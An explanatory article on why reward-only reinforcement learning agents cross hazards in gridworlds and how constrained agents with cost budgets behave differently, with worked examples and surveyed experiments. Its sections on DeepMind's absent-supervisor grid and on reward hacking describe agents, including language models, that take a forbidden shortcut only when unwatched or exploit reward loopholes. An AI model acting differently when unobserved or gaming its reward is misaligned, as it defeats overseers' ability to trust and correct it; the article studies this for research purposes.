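# Why reward-maximizing agents cross hazards in gridworlds, and what constrained agents do differently

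## Background: gridworlds, rewards, costs and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after it acts, and over many attempts the agent shifts toward the actions that led to higher totals. Researchers who study how such agents go wrong often use gridworlds, small worlds of square cells in which the agent moves one cell at a time. Many gridworlds are simple enough that a person can work out the best behavior by hand and compare it with what the agent learned.

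In one standard demonstration, the grid has a starting cell, a goal and some hazard cells that the designer wants the agent to avoid. An agent trained on reward alone takes the shortest route to the goal, which crosses a hazard. An agent trained under a limit on hazard entries takes a longer route around it. The first agent has usually solved the problem its designer wrote down, even though it may look badly trained. The second agent has solved a different problem, which includes the limit.

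### States, actions, transitions and rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual formal description of such a task. Its main parts are states, actions, transitions and a reward.

The states are the situations the agent can be in. On a grid with fixed walls, the state is the cell the agent occupies, so a ten-by-ten grid has at most a hundred states. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test environments from DeepMind, includes a grid with a box that the agent can push, so the state there must include the positions of both the agent and the box. This is required by the Markov property, which gives the process its name. The property holds when the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, so that knowing the earlier history would add nothing.

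The actions in the DeepMind grids are left, right, up and down. The transitions give the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. When movement is certain, "right" always takes the agent to the cell on the right, or leaves it in place if a wall is in the way. Other grids add slips, a small chance that a move takes the agent to a random neighboring cell. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set this chance at 5 percent to represent errors in a robot's sensing and control. Slips are more frequent in the textbook example that Bista (2026) gives in *Reinforcement Learning*, where "right" works 80 percent of the time and sends the agent up 10 percent of the time and down 10 percent of the time. Slips matter near a hazard because an agent moving along its edge may land in it without choosing to.

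The reward is a number that the agent receives after each move. In the DeepMind grids it is −1 for every step, with +50 for entering the goal. An episode is one run from start to finish, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 100 steps. A designer chose these numbers. As Bista puts it, "The reward is part of the model, not a fact of nature." If the designer wants the agent to avoid hazards but leaves that preference out of the reward, an agent that learns only from reward cannot learn it.

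### Policies and returns

A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. On a grid, one can draw a policy by putting an arrow in every cell. Unlike a route from start to goal, a policy also covers cells that the agent would reach only by slipping. A random policy can have several arrows in a cell, each with a probability, such as 0.7 for up and 0.3 for right. Under standard assumptions, an agent that maximizes only reward doesn't need a random policy, because some policy with one fixed action per state does at least as well as any other.

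The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. With the DeepMind numbers, an episode that reaches the goal in 8 moves has a return of 50 − 8 = 42. One that takes 12 moves has a return of 38, and one that wanders until time runs out has a return of −100. When chance is involved, the same policy can produce different returns in different episodes, so we compare policies by their expected return, the average over many episodes. A policy that takes 8 moves in 90% of episodes and 12 moves in the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 42 + 0.1 × 38 = 41.6.

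Many formulations also discount later rewards. They multiply the reward at each further step by another factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, and with γ near 1, distant rewards count almost in full. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that have no natural end. On a grid, it can also make an agent prefer short routes even without a step penalty. Suppose the designer drops the penalty of 1 per step and leaves only the 50 points at the goal. Without discounting, routes of 8 and 12 moves are equally good. With γ = 0.9, the goal is worth 0.9⁷ × 50 ≈ 23.9 to an agent that arrives on its eighth move and 0.9¹¹ × 50 ≈ 15.7 to one that arrives on its twelfth. Leike and colleagues leave discounting out of their environments, but their agents still discount during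 training to help optimization.

### How standard agents learn

Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate the return that will follow each action in each state, and favor the action with the highest estimate. DQN (deep Q-network) computes these estimates with a neural network instead of storing them in a table. Policy optimizers such as A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjust the action probabilities directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers the two families in separate chapters, but the two families overlap. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts A2C in a mixed class because it learns both a value estimate and a policy.

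This division hardly matters for hazards, because all of these methods aim only to maximize expected return. They differ in how fast they learn, how stable they are and how much data they need, and any of them can fail to find the best policy. But swapping DQN for PPO gives an agent no new incentive to avoid a hazard cell that the reward doesn't penalize.

### The cost signal and the budget

To limit hazard entries, the designer first has to count them, usually with a second signal called the cost. Each step produces a cost as well as a reward. The cost is 1 if the agent enters a hazard cell and 0 otherwise. The budget, d, is the maximum total cost allowed per episode.

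Chow and colleagues use a 25-by-25 grid that keeps reward and cost separate. It contains obstacles that the agent can pass through but should avoid. Each move subtracts 1 from the return and reaching the destination adds 1000, while each obstacle crossed adds 1 to the cost. An episode that reaches the destination in 30 moves and crosses three obstacles has a return of 970 and a cost of 3. An episode that reaches it in 30 moves without crossing any obstacles has the same return and a cost of 0, so an agent that learns only from returns cannot tell the two apart. The experiments used cost budgets of 1 and 5. A policy that crossed three obstacles every time would stay within the larger budget but exceed the smaller one.

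Control engineers have long used "cost" to mean the main objective with its sign reversed, which the controller minimizes. Chow and colleagues follow this usage and call the hazard count a "constraint cost". In most recent work on safe reinforcement learning, though, "cost" means only the constrained signal, such as the hazard count.

The budget normally applies to the average cost over episodes. A policy that enters hazard cells five times in one episode out of five, and never in the other four, has an expected cost of 1 and so meets a budget of 1. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a grid whose unsafe region represents overheating in a chemical process. The constraint keeps the average low over many episodes, but single violations remain possible. A budget of zero rules out even rare entries, because the hazard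 count cannot be negative, and on a grid where the agent can slip, there may be no policy that meets it. A policy is feasible if it keeps within budget, and a problem is feasible if at least one such policy exists.

### Two objectives

An MDP with costs and budgets added is a constrained MDP. The general definition, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) set out in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, allows any number of cost signals, each with its own limit, but one cost and one budget are enough for a hazard on a grid. Let R be the total reward of an episode, C its total cost, and E the average over episodes when the agent follows policy π. The two problems then look like this:

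| | Unconstrained agent | Constrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Signals used in training | reward | reward and cost |
| Policies to choose from | all | feasible ones only |
| Objective | maximize E[R] over π | maximize E[R] over π, subject to E[C] ≤ d |

The constrained problem adds only the inequality. The reward stays the same, and the agent gains nothing by staying further below the budget than necessary. Two feasible policies with the same expected return are therefore equally good for the constrained agent, even if one enters the hazard more often.

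The constrained agent chooses from a smaller set of policies, so its best expected return cannot exceed the unconstrained agent's. The two returns are equal whenever some highest-return policy stays within the budget, for instance when the hazard is far from every short route, and the two agents might then behave identically. The constrained agent has to give up some return only when every highest-return policy exceeds the budget.

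Formulations differ in whether they discount future reward and cost. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses plain sums for both, as in the table. Achiam and colleagues discount both. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the reward but not the cost. If γ is 0.99, a hazard entry twenty steps into the episode counts as about 0.82 of an entry, so a discounted budget allows more late entries than early ones. On a short grid, the plain count is easier to interpret.

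Achiam and colleagues note that, under mild technical conditions, some optimal policy for a constrained problem is stationary, which means that it applies the same rule at every step, whatever happened before. The agent therefore doesn't need to remember how much of its budget it has spent, but it may need to choose randomly. Suppose a grid offers a short route with one hazard entry and a long route with none, and the budget allows 0.5 entries on average. An agent that tosses a coin at the fork uses exactly that budget and has a higher expected return than one that always takes the long route. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, an article from 1996, shows that if a discounted problem with M constraints is feasible, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy with one fixed action per state. With a single budget, such a policy chooses randomly in at most one state,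 between two moves.

### Where the ideas come from

Constrained MDPs come from operations research and control engineering, and predate deep reinforcement learning. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) the classic book on the subject. The book studies a single controller with several aims, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and minimizes one cost subject to limits on the others. It covers linear programming, which finds the best policy for a finite problem with known transitions, and the Lagrangian approach, which turns the limit into an adjustable penalty rate and is still used in many training methods. Neither carried over directly to neural networks that learn from samples. In May 2017 Achiam and colleagues presented Constrained Policy Optimization, the first general-purpose policy-search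 method for constrained reinforcement learning with guarantees of near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration, and tested it on simulated walking robots. That November, DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* presented eight safety problems as tiny grids and scored agents by a function hidden from them instead of by a cost and a budget. Chow and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2018. They cited the safety problems in the DeepMind grids as their motivation, posed the crossing of an obstacle-strewn grid as a constrained MDP, and compared constrained agents with an ordinary DQN. Many algorithms have appeared since, but the problem statement has barely changed, and *SGPC* (2026), a recent training method, still begins with a reward, a cost and a limit d.

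## The demonstration: when the shortest route runs through the hazard

A grid of three rows and five columns is enough to show the effect. The agent starts at the left end of the middle row, the goal is at the right end, and the three cells between them are hazards. Crossing a hazard cell takes one move, like crossing any other cell. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the episode. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is, and every other move takes it in the direction it chose.

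The straight route takes 4 moves, for a return of 50 − 4 = 46, and enters all three hazard cells. One detour goes up one row, right four cells and down again. It takes 6 moves, for a return of 44, and enters no hazard cells. The mirror-image detour through the bottom row has the same return.

A route that crosses only one or two of the hazard cells scores no better than one that avoids all three. The goal lies four columns to the right, so every route needs at least four moves to the right, and a route with only those four moves stays in the middle row and enters all three hazards. Leaving the middle row and coming back adds two moves. Any route that misses even one hazard cell therefore takes at least six moves, and six moves are enough to miss all of them. So the choice is between 46 points with three hazard entries and 44 points with none.

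### Why crossing is the correct answer

The best policy comes from working backward from the goal. Let the value of a cell be the highest return that the agent can still collect from there. A cell next to the goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49, a cell two moves away is worth 48, and so on. In general,

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + V(s') \,\right]$$

where s is the current cell, a is a move, r(s,a) is the reward for that move and s′ is the cell it leads to. The goal itself has a value of 0, because the episode ends there. The rule gives these values:

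| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 45 | 46 | 47 | 48 | 49 |
| Middle row | 46 (start) | 47 (hazard) | 48 (hazard) | 49 (hazard) | goal |
| Bottom row | 45 | 46 | 47 | 48 | 49 |

From the start, moving right is worth −1 + 47 = 46, while moving up or down is worth −1 + 45 = 44. Moving left, into the wall, is worth −1 + 46 = 45, because the agent wastes one move and can then still go straight. Under this reward, bumping into the wall is therefore better than starting the detour.

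The calculation did not use the positions of the hazards. If the designer relabeled the three hazard cells as ordinary floor, the rewards, the transitions and every number in the table would stay the same. An agent trained on reward alone therefore has the same best policy on both grids.

The table also shows that the agent isn't drawn to hazards. In the second cell of the top row, moving right along the detour and stepping down into the hazard are both worth −1 + 47 = 46, so the agent has no preference between them. From the starting cell, it crosses the hazards only because they lie on the one shortest route.

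Better training makes the agent cross the hazard more reliably. Suppose an agent has learned to reach the goal without wasted moves, and goes straight in a fraction p of its episodes and takes the detour in the rest. Its expected return per episode is 44 + 2p, and its expected number of hazard entries is 3p. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the return from 45 to 45.8 and the hazard entries from 1.5 to 2.7. More data, a better optimizer or a larger network can raise its return toward 46 only by raising its hazard entries toward 3. An agent that still took the detour after long training would have failed to learn its task.

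Discounting slightly strengthens the agent's preference for the straight route. At a discount factor of 0.99, the straight route is worth about 44.6 and the detour about 41.7, so the gap grows from 2 points to 2.9.

The 3-by-5 grid is a pure example of what Leike and colleagues call a specification problem. The reward leaves out something the designer wants, so an agent gains no reward by providing it. They distinguish this from robustness problems, such as coping with a changed map, which make reward harder to collect, so any agent that overcomes them gains reward.

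### The same grid with a budget

If each hazard entry counts as a cost of 1 and the budget is 0, the straight route is no longer feasible. The constrained agent takes the detour, which has the best feasible return, 44, and gives up 2 points.

If the budget is raised to 1, the constrained agent can cross the hazard in one episode out of three and go around it in the other two. This uses the full budget and earns 44⅔ on average. With a budget of 3 or more, the constraint has no effect, and the agent crosses every time, as the unconstrained agent does.

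*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) gives a larger example of the same kind, a rough model of a rover on Mars. Cells with steep slopes carry a higher average cost, and the constraint limits how often the rover enters them. The rover earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches its destination and then returns to the origin, so a faster route lets it arrive more often. The best policy always takes the higher-cost route when there is no constraint, but chooses randomly between the two routes when the constraint applies.

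Hand calculation identifies the best policy on a grid this small, but it doesn't show that learning agents find that policy, or that constrained agents stay within budget on grids with too many routes to list.

### A 25-by-25 grid with scattered obstacles

Chow and colleagues ran the standard experiment on the 25-by-25 grid described earlier, with its reward of 1000 at the goal and cost of 1 per obstacle. The agent starts in one corner, and the goal lies at a random position along the opposite side. The obstacle density is 0.3. Episodes last at most 200 steps in the standard setting, and the reported results are averages over 20 trials.

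The shortest route from the corner to the goal takes 36 moves on average. If obstacles fill 30 percent of the cells, an agent that takes a shortest route and ignores obstacles will enter about ten of them, which is twice the larger budget of 5 and ten times the smaller budget of 1.

An agent can stay within budget without losing much return, however. The 3-by-5 grid has only one shortest route, but this grid has more than a billion, because the 24 moves in one direction and 12 in the other can come in any order. Some of those routes meet far fewer obstacles than others. Longer routes also reduce the return only slightly, because the reward at the goal is large. Ten extra moves lower the return from 964 to 954, or about 1 percent. The grid therefore tests whether an agent takes the hazards into account at all, more than whether it will give up a lot of return to avoid them.

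In the first set of experiments, the programs already knew the rewards and transitions, so they only had to plan. Chow and colleagues varied the obstacle density from 0 to 0.5 and computed two reference policies, one that maximized return and one that minimized cost. Because the programs didn't have to explore or estimate anything, ignorance can't explain any obstacles on the return-maximizing route.

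The constrained planners fell between these references in different ways:

- Four methods replaced the budget for the whole episode with stricter conditions at each step. They stayed feasible, but their returns barely improved on the cautious policy they started from.
- Safe policy iteration, one of the new methods, was feasible and earned good returns at every density.
- Safe value iteration, the other new method, was always feasible and came close to the best return at low densities, but its returns worsened as obstacles became denser.
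- The Lagrangian method came close to the best return in most settings but began to exceed the budget at higher densities.

Linear programming can compute the best policy exactly, but it scales poorly. On a 60-by-60 grid, it took over 9,500 seconds, while safe policy iteration took about 1,500 seconds (about 60 rounds of roughly 25 seconds each).

In the second set, the agents had to learn from experience. Chow and colleagues trained two unconstrained agents, DQN and DPI. DPI is an approximate form of policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the returns of the current policy and improving it. The constrained versions, SDQN and SDPI, limit their updates with a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory. The researchers also trained a Lagrangian agent as another baseline and chose its penalty rate by an extensive search. All the agents began from a random policy. The researchers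 repeated the comparison with budgets of 1 and 5, and with two kinds of input, either the agent's location alone or a color image of the entire map.

SDQN and SDPI solved the task in all four versions while respecting the budget, and in some of them their returns were similar to those of DQN and DPI. Once either agent found a feasible policy, its policies stayed feasible for the rest of training. The Lagrangian agent often had lower returns, exceeded the budget more often during training and was very sensitive to its starting conditions. With a budget of 5 and location-only input, it failed in some cases to stay within budget throughout. A variant that adjusted the penalty rate during training did no better and sometimes worse.

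Chow and colleagues present these results as learning curves, which are better for ranking the methods than for measuring precisely how much they differ. The curves show that adding a constraint to the problem does not ensure that an agent will satisfy it, since the Lagrangian agent had the same budget as SDQN and SDPI and still exceeded it.

### A smaller grid and a single learning rule

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (Satija, Amortila and Pineau, 2020) repeats the experiment on a 12-by-12 grid, with the same rewards and the same 5 percent chance of a random move. Pits replace the obstacles at the same density, 0.3. Each pit has a cost of 10 and the budget is 20, so an agent may cross two pits per episode on average. By the same rough calculation, a shortest route chosen without regard to pits takes about 18 moves and crosses about five pits.

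The experiment compares an unconstrained agent with two constrained ones, one using the Lyapunov method and the other using a new method that also estimates the cost the agent has already incurred on its way to the current cell. All three learn with n-step SARSA, a value-based method that estimates the returns of the policy the agent is following. The agents received only their location as input and trained for 200,000 episodes with 20 random seeds. Because all three use the same learning rule, a difference in pit entries between the unconstrained agent and the others is hard to attribute to one algorithm learning better than another.

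The new method kept to the budget better than the Lyapunov method but earned somewhat less reward, which Satija and colleagues describe as the expected trade-off. Both constrained agents started from a random policy and exceeded the budget at the start of training. The researchers consider some of these violations unavoidable, since an agent with no prior knowledge of the pits has to discover them by exploring.

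Researchers still use this design. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) places lava on 20 percent of a 10-by-10 grid and assigns a cost of 1 to each step onto it. The agent can cross the lava, and the episode ends early only if the agent reaches the goal. The agent also has a battery that drains by 5 percent per step and recharges when the agent stands still. There is a further penalty when the charge falls below 10 percent, so the agent has to balance two limits against its progress to the goal.

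### A fine that depends on who is watching

In the grids so far, the reward includes no penalty for the hazard. Leike and colleagues also built a grid, called absent supervisor, in which it sometimes does. A short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile, and a longer path avoids it. At the start of each episode, a coin toss decides whether a supervisor is present, and the agent can see the result. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile if the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The designers want the agent to take the long path every time, so the hidden score they use to evaluate it deducts 30 points for stepping on the tile whether or not the supervisor is present.

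Suppose the long path takes k extra moves, where k is between 1 and 29. The short path saves k points, but it loses 30 if the supervisor is present. An agent that maximizes the visible reward therefore takes the long path when the supervisor is present and the short path otherwise.

Leike and colleagues trained two agents on the grid: A2C and Rainbow, an extension of DQN. Both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. The researchers trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs to reduce noise. The behavior therefore appears in the better-performing runs, as expected if crossing is the correct solution to the problem as written.

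The agent's behavior depends on being able to see whether the supervisor is present. If it couldn't, it would face an average fine of 15 points for crossing and would always take the detour, as long as that added fewer than 15 moves. Leike and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, in which random inspections give the agent a constant incentive to behave as if someone were watching.

Language models show a similar gap between visible reward and hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the DeepMind grids to text and tested four models on them without any training. On the absent supervisor grid, all four tended to take the short path whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 points of visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. Each uncharged fine is worth 30 points, so the 14.7-point difference corresponds to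 about 0.49 unpunished crossings per episode. The supervisor is absent in about half of the episodes, so the model must have crossed in nearly all of those.

The prompts gave the models the grid, their symbol on it and the four moves, but no goal, no rewards and no mention of a fine. A model that crosses in front of the supervisor and is fined probably doesn't know the rule, so it would be an exaggeration to call this exploitation.

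The training experiments in the same paper are closer to the original. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the visible reward. Before training, these models scored near the minimum on both measures. After training, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, earned a visible reward of about 40, roughly the maximum, but a hidden score of only about 25. An agent that crosses in every unsupervised episode and in no supervised one would produce a gap of 15.

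Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to poor exploration, saying the models settle on the short path before they discover the safe one. That can explain weak results in supervised episodes, where the long path earns more, but not in unsupervised ones, where it earns less and discovering it would give the model no reason to take it. Their follow-up test fits this reading, since prompting the model to explore delayed the unsafe policy but didn't prevent it.

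### Is the result built in?

A critic can say that the designers of these grids built in the result. Nobody told the agent to avoid the hazard, so its failure to do so is no discovery. This is true of the 3-by-5 grid. The crossing follows from the rewards by arithmetic, and training an agent only confirms that it can find the best route. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) of DeepMind said much the same about their own results in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, calling the failures "unsurprising" because nobody had designed the agents to solve these problems.

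The objection is less clear about how a designer would tell the agent. The designer could put information about the hazard into the agent's input, or make the hazard affect the objective the agent is trained to maximize. The experiments suggest that, for ordinary reinforcement learning agents, only the second reliably changes their behavior.

In one version of the experiment by Chow and colleagues, DQN received an image of the whole map, including the obstacles, which gave it all the information it needed to go around them. But the image didn't change the reward, so the policy with the highest return stayed the same.

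DeepMind's island grid goes further by giving the agent a running measurement of its distance from the nearest water, which the agent should never enter. A2C and Rainbow both learned to reach the goal, but stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Leike and colleagues explain that neither algorithm is equipped to handle the constraint, so "it just gets ignored". Entering the water ends the episode, so the reward does eventually discourage it, and the failure is limited to the learning period.

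Language models are a different case because they can follow an instruction that isn't part of the reward. Çağatan and Zhao tested this on DeepMind's boat race grid, where an agent should complete laps of a track but can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.06 when the prompt gave no goal and 21.96 when the prompt told it to complete laps. A version of the model that reasons at length before each move scored 48.42 without any instruction, so the researchers conclude that missing instructions aren't the main cause of the gap.

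A milder reading of the numbers is possible. Even with the instruction, the first model collected only 6.82 of about 50 possible points of visible reward. It seems to have had trouble getting round the track at all, rather than giving up laps in exchange for reward. The instruction also helped this model a good deal, improving its hidden score by 31 points.

Even a very small signal can lead a language model to prefer the longer route. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet receives a warning when something dangerous happens and writes safety rules for itself over several rounds. On DeepMind's box-pushing grid, the agent noted in its first rule only that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous and entering from the west was safe. By the last round it had written: "A 2-step detour that eliminates all warnings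 is always worth the cost." The detour on the 3-by-5 grid also takes two extra moves. So the critic is right that a missing signal explains much of the crossing.

Leike and colleagues anticipated the objection that their tests are unfair. They accept that it is reasonable if you think a well-designed agent should optimize exactly the reward it receives, but they give two reasons for testing agents this way. The tests help designers recognize the behavior that a faulty reward produces. They also show the problem with maximizing reward without restriction. Since any reward may contain mistakes, the researchers want agents "not to follow the objective to the letter, but rather in spirit".

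The first reason is sound. Designers leave things out of rewards, and a grid where everyone can see what is missing is a good place to study the consequences. The second reason requires an agent that treats the reward as evidence of what its designer wants, which A2C and DQN do not do.

A constrained agent follows its objective just as literally as an unconstrained one, and it does better only because the designer has written a better objective. On the 3-by-5 grid with a budget of 3, it walks through all three hazards in every episode. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent trained on the hidden score would not count as progress on their tests, and a cost signal that marks every hazard cell comes close to giving the agent that score. Designers can still use such a signal in practice, where they often know which cells are dangerous. But an agent that avoids marked hazards gives no evidence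 that it would avoid unmarked ones.

The demonstration shows that competence at a task is no evidence of safety when the reward omits the hazard. An agent can reach the goal every time by the shortest route and enter every hazard on the way. A tester who measures only return will rank it above an agent that goes around the hazards.

How often this happens outside such grids depends on the layout. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) reports that an unconstrained agent games its reward for cleaning up dirt and that a constrained agent stops doing so, but it claims only that the problem and the fix occur on the single fixed layout it tested. The constrained agent also left two of the four units of dirt uncleaned, apparently because it hadn't finished learning to navigate. An agent that does less of its task has fewer chances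 to commit violations, so a low violation count needs to be read alongside the amount of work done.

Whether the unconstrained agent enters hazards in the 3-by-5 grid depends on the layout. Moving the three hazard cells up one row clears the straight route, and the agent then reaches the goal in 4 moves without entering a hazard, even with no budget and no change to its reward. A tester who saw only that grid might call the agent careful. Leike and colleagues point out that tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none.

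## Three different reasons an agent enters a hazard

Moving the hazards up one row also changes whether the constrained agent enters them. Suppose this agent learned the detour through the top row on the original 3-by-5 grid and sees only its own location. On the new map it repeats those moves and walks through all three hazard cells, while the unconstrained agent goes straight to the goal and touches none. Someone who watched the agents only on the new map might conclude that the constraint had backfired.

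The unconstrained agent crosses hazards on the original map because its reward makes crossing the best policy. The constrained agent crosses them on the new map because it learned its route on a different map. An agent may also step into a hazard while it is still learning, because it is trying out moves. These entries look alike on screen, but a remedy for one kind often doesn't prevent another.

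To tell the three reasons apart, one can run the trained agent on its training map with exploration (the random moves it makes in order to learn) switched off. If it still enters hazards, and no route around them has a higher return, the cause is the reward. If it enters them only with exploration switched on, the cause is exploration. If it avoids hazards on the training map and enters them only on a new one, the cause is the change of map. The comparison of returns matters because a half-trained agent can also enter hazards on its training map. Where moves can slip, even a well-trained agent will sometimes enter a hazard.

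### Crossing because the reward favors it

On the 3-by-5 grid, crossing earns 2 points more than going round, so longer training only makes the agent cross more reliably. More varied training doesn't help either, because an agent that maximizes reward alone learns to take the shortest route on every map, whether or not hazards lie on it. Preventing this requires changing what the agent maximizes or limiting which policies it may choose from, as a budget does.

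Leike and colleagues suggest that safety research should prioritize faulty rewards over exploration or changed maps, because an agent has no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

### When the hazard ends the episode

So far, the agent could walk through the hazards in the worked grid and carry on. In many grids, entering a hazard ends the episode instead. On the 3-by-5 grid, that change reverses the unconstrained agent's choice. Its first move to the right now loses 1 point and ends the episode before it can collect the 50 points at the goal, so the straight route returns −1. The detour still earns 44, so the agent takes it without any constraint or penalty.

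The bonus at the goal keeps the agent out of the hazards. Without the bonus, the detour has a return of −6, and stepping into the first hazard has a return of −1. The agent then steps in, because it loses a point for every further move and the hazard is the quickest way to stop moving.

| | Straight ahead | Detour | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passable hazards, +50 at the goal | 46 | 44 | cross |
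| Hazards end the episode, +50 at the goal | −1 | 44 | go round |
| Passable hazards, no bonus | −4 | −6 | cross |
| Hazards end the episode, no bonus | −1 | −6 | enter the first hazard |

With a bonus of B points, the detour is worth B − 6. It takes five more moves than stepping into the hazard, so the agent goes round whenever B is greater than 5. On a larger grid, where the goal is farther away, the bonus has to be larger to have the same effect.

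A large bonus for reaching the goal protects the agent only if the agent finds the goal. Çağatan and Zhao saw this when they trained small language models on a text version of DeepMind's island grid, where entering the water ends the episode. A model that wandered until the 50-step limit scored −50, while one that walked into the water after two steps scored about −2. The training method compares several attempts and reinforces the better ones, so it reinforced walking into the water. The models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters settled on this behavior. One training run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal and scored about 45, but other runs did not.

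The researchers think the models mistook water for the goal, probably because both end the episode. The rewards would produce the same behavior without that mistake, since −2 is higher than −50. Either way, drowning was the best outcome the models had come across, but not the best policy under the reward. Finding the goal more often during training would have changed the ranking.

Whether a hazard is passable or terminal also affects what an experiment can show. The obstacles in the 25-by-25 grid are passable, so an agent can enter ten of them and still collect the full bonus. If a hazard ends the episode and the bonus is large, the reward already discourages entry, so any remaining entries usually come from exploration or a changed map.

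Ending the episode at the first hazard entry also changes what a budget means. No episode can then contain more than one entry, so a budget of 1 rules out nothing. The expected number of violations equals the probability of a violation, a fact that Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) use in *Assured RL*. A budget of 0.1 therefore allows the agent to enter a hazard in one episode out of ten.

### Entering while exploring

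An agent that starts with no knowledge of a grid has to learn what its moves do. DeepMind's island grid tests whether it can learn this safely. The agent is a robot that breaks if it enters the water, and the designers want it to keep its distance from the water above zero during and after learning.

A2C and Rainbow failed this test in 2017, entering the water more than 100 times while they learned to reach the goal. Rainbow's moves were all random at first, and Leike and colleagues reduced the random share to 1 percent over the first 900,000 of its million training steps. The final scores don't reflect what happened during training, because an agent that wrecked a hundred robots can finish with the same policy and return as one that wrecked none.

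A heavier penalty doesn't stop such entries, even if it is infinite. Castellano and colleagues trained agents to find their way through a maze in which touching a wall counted as a violation. One group used ordinary Q-learning with a reward of minus infinity for touching a wall. These agents made a random move 10 percent of the time, and in a narrow corridor two of the four possible moves led into a wall, so each step there had a 5 percent chance of a collision. No penalty could reduce that chance, because random moves ignore the learned values. In 1,000 runs, these agents kept hitting walls throughout training.

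The other group permanently ruled out any move that had proved unsafe, along with any move that led only to cells with no safe moves left. Their collisions leveled off, and they learned the maze about as quickly as the first group. They still had to hit a wall to learn it was there, so the method prevents only repeated violations.

Penalties can also make an agent too cautious to learn. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained DQN agents on four versions of the island grid, chosen at random for each episode, with a penalty for entering the water. After some early failures, the agents rated nearly every cell as dangerous. They eventually just stepped back and forth between two or three cells near the start, avoiding the water but rarely reaching the goal.

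Adding the distance to the nearest water to the agents' input solved the problem. The agents learned that cells one step from the water were risky and cells three steps away were not, explored more of the island and found the best policy. Rainbow and A2C had not used the same measurement in 2017. In the later experiment, the distance was part of the network's input and helped predict a penalty, so ordinary reward learning was enough to make the agents use it. Adding the distance made learning more efficient but did not guarantee safety.

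### Cliff walking: two agents that explore in the same way

Cliff walking, a standard textbook example, shows how exploration can affect the route an agent learns. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move. If it steps off the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start, but the episode continues until the agent reaches the goal.

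The shortest safe route goes up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal. It takes 13 moves, for a return of −13. A route along the top row takes 17 moves and has a return of −17.

Two value-based agents, Q-learning and Sarsa, explore this grid in the same way. In 90 percent of moves they take the action with the highest estimated value, and in the other 10 percent they pick one of the four directions at random. Any particular wrong move therefore has a probability of 2.5 percent. After each move, both adjust the value of the action they have just taken toward a target:

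$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Here s′ is the cell the agent has reached, and γ is 1 because the task has no discounting. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in s′. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes there, which is sometimes random.

Suppose the agent moves right along the edge and then, by chance, steps down off the cliff. Q-learning lowers its estimate for stepping down from that cell, but not for the earlier move to the right, because the best action in that cell is still to keep going right. The edge route keeps its value of −13 however often the agent falls, so Q-learning learns to follow it.

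Sarsa updates the value of each move using the action the agent takes next, so a fall lowers the value of the move before it. After a move along the edge, the agent steps off the cliff about 2.5 percent of the time, losing 100 points and returning to the start. Each edge cell lowers the route's value by at least 2.5 points, or about 25 points over ten cells. The route along the top row takes only 4 extra moves, so Sarsa learns that one instead.

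In the published learning curves, Sarsa levels off at a return of about −25 per episode and Q-learning at about −50. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for Q-learning. The agent has a 2.5 percent chance of stepping into the cliff from the starting cell and from each of the ten edge cells, so about 24 percent of attempts end in a fall (1 − 0.975¹¹). It therefore falls roughly a third of a time per episode on average, which loses about 32 points. It loses about 15 more for its moves and a few for starting over.

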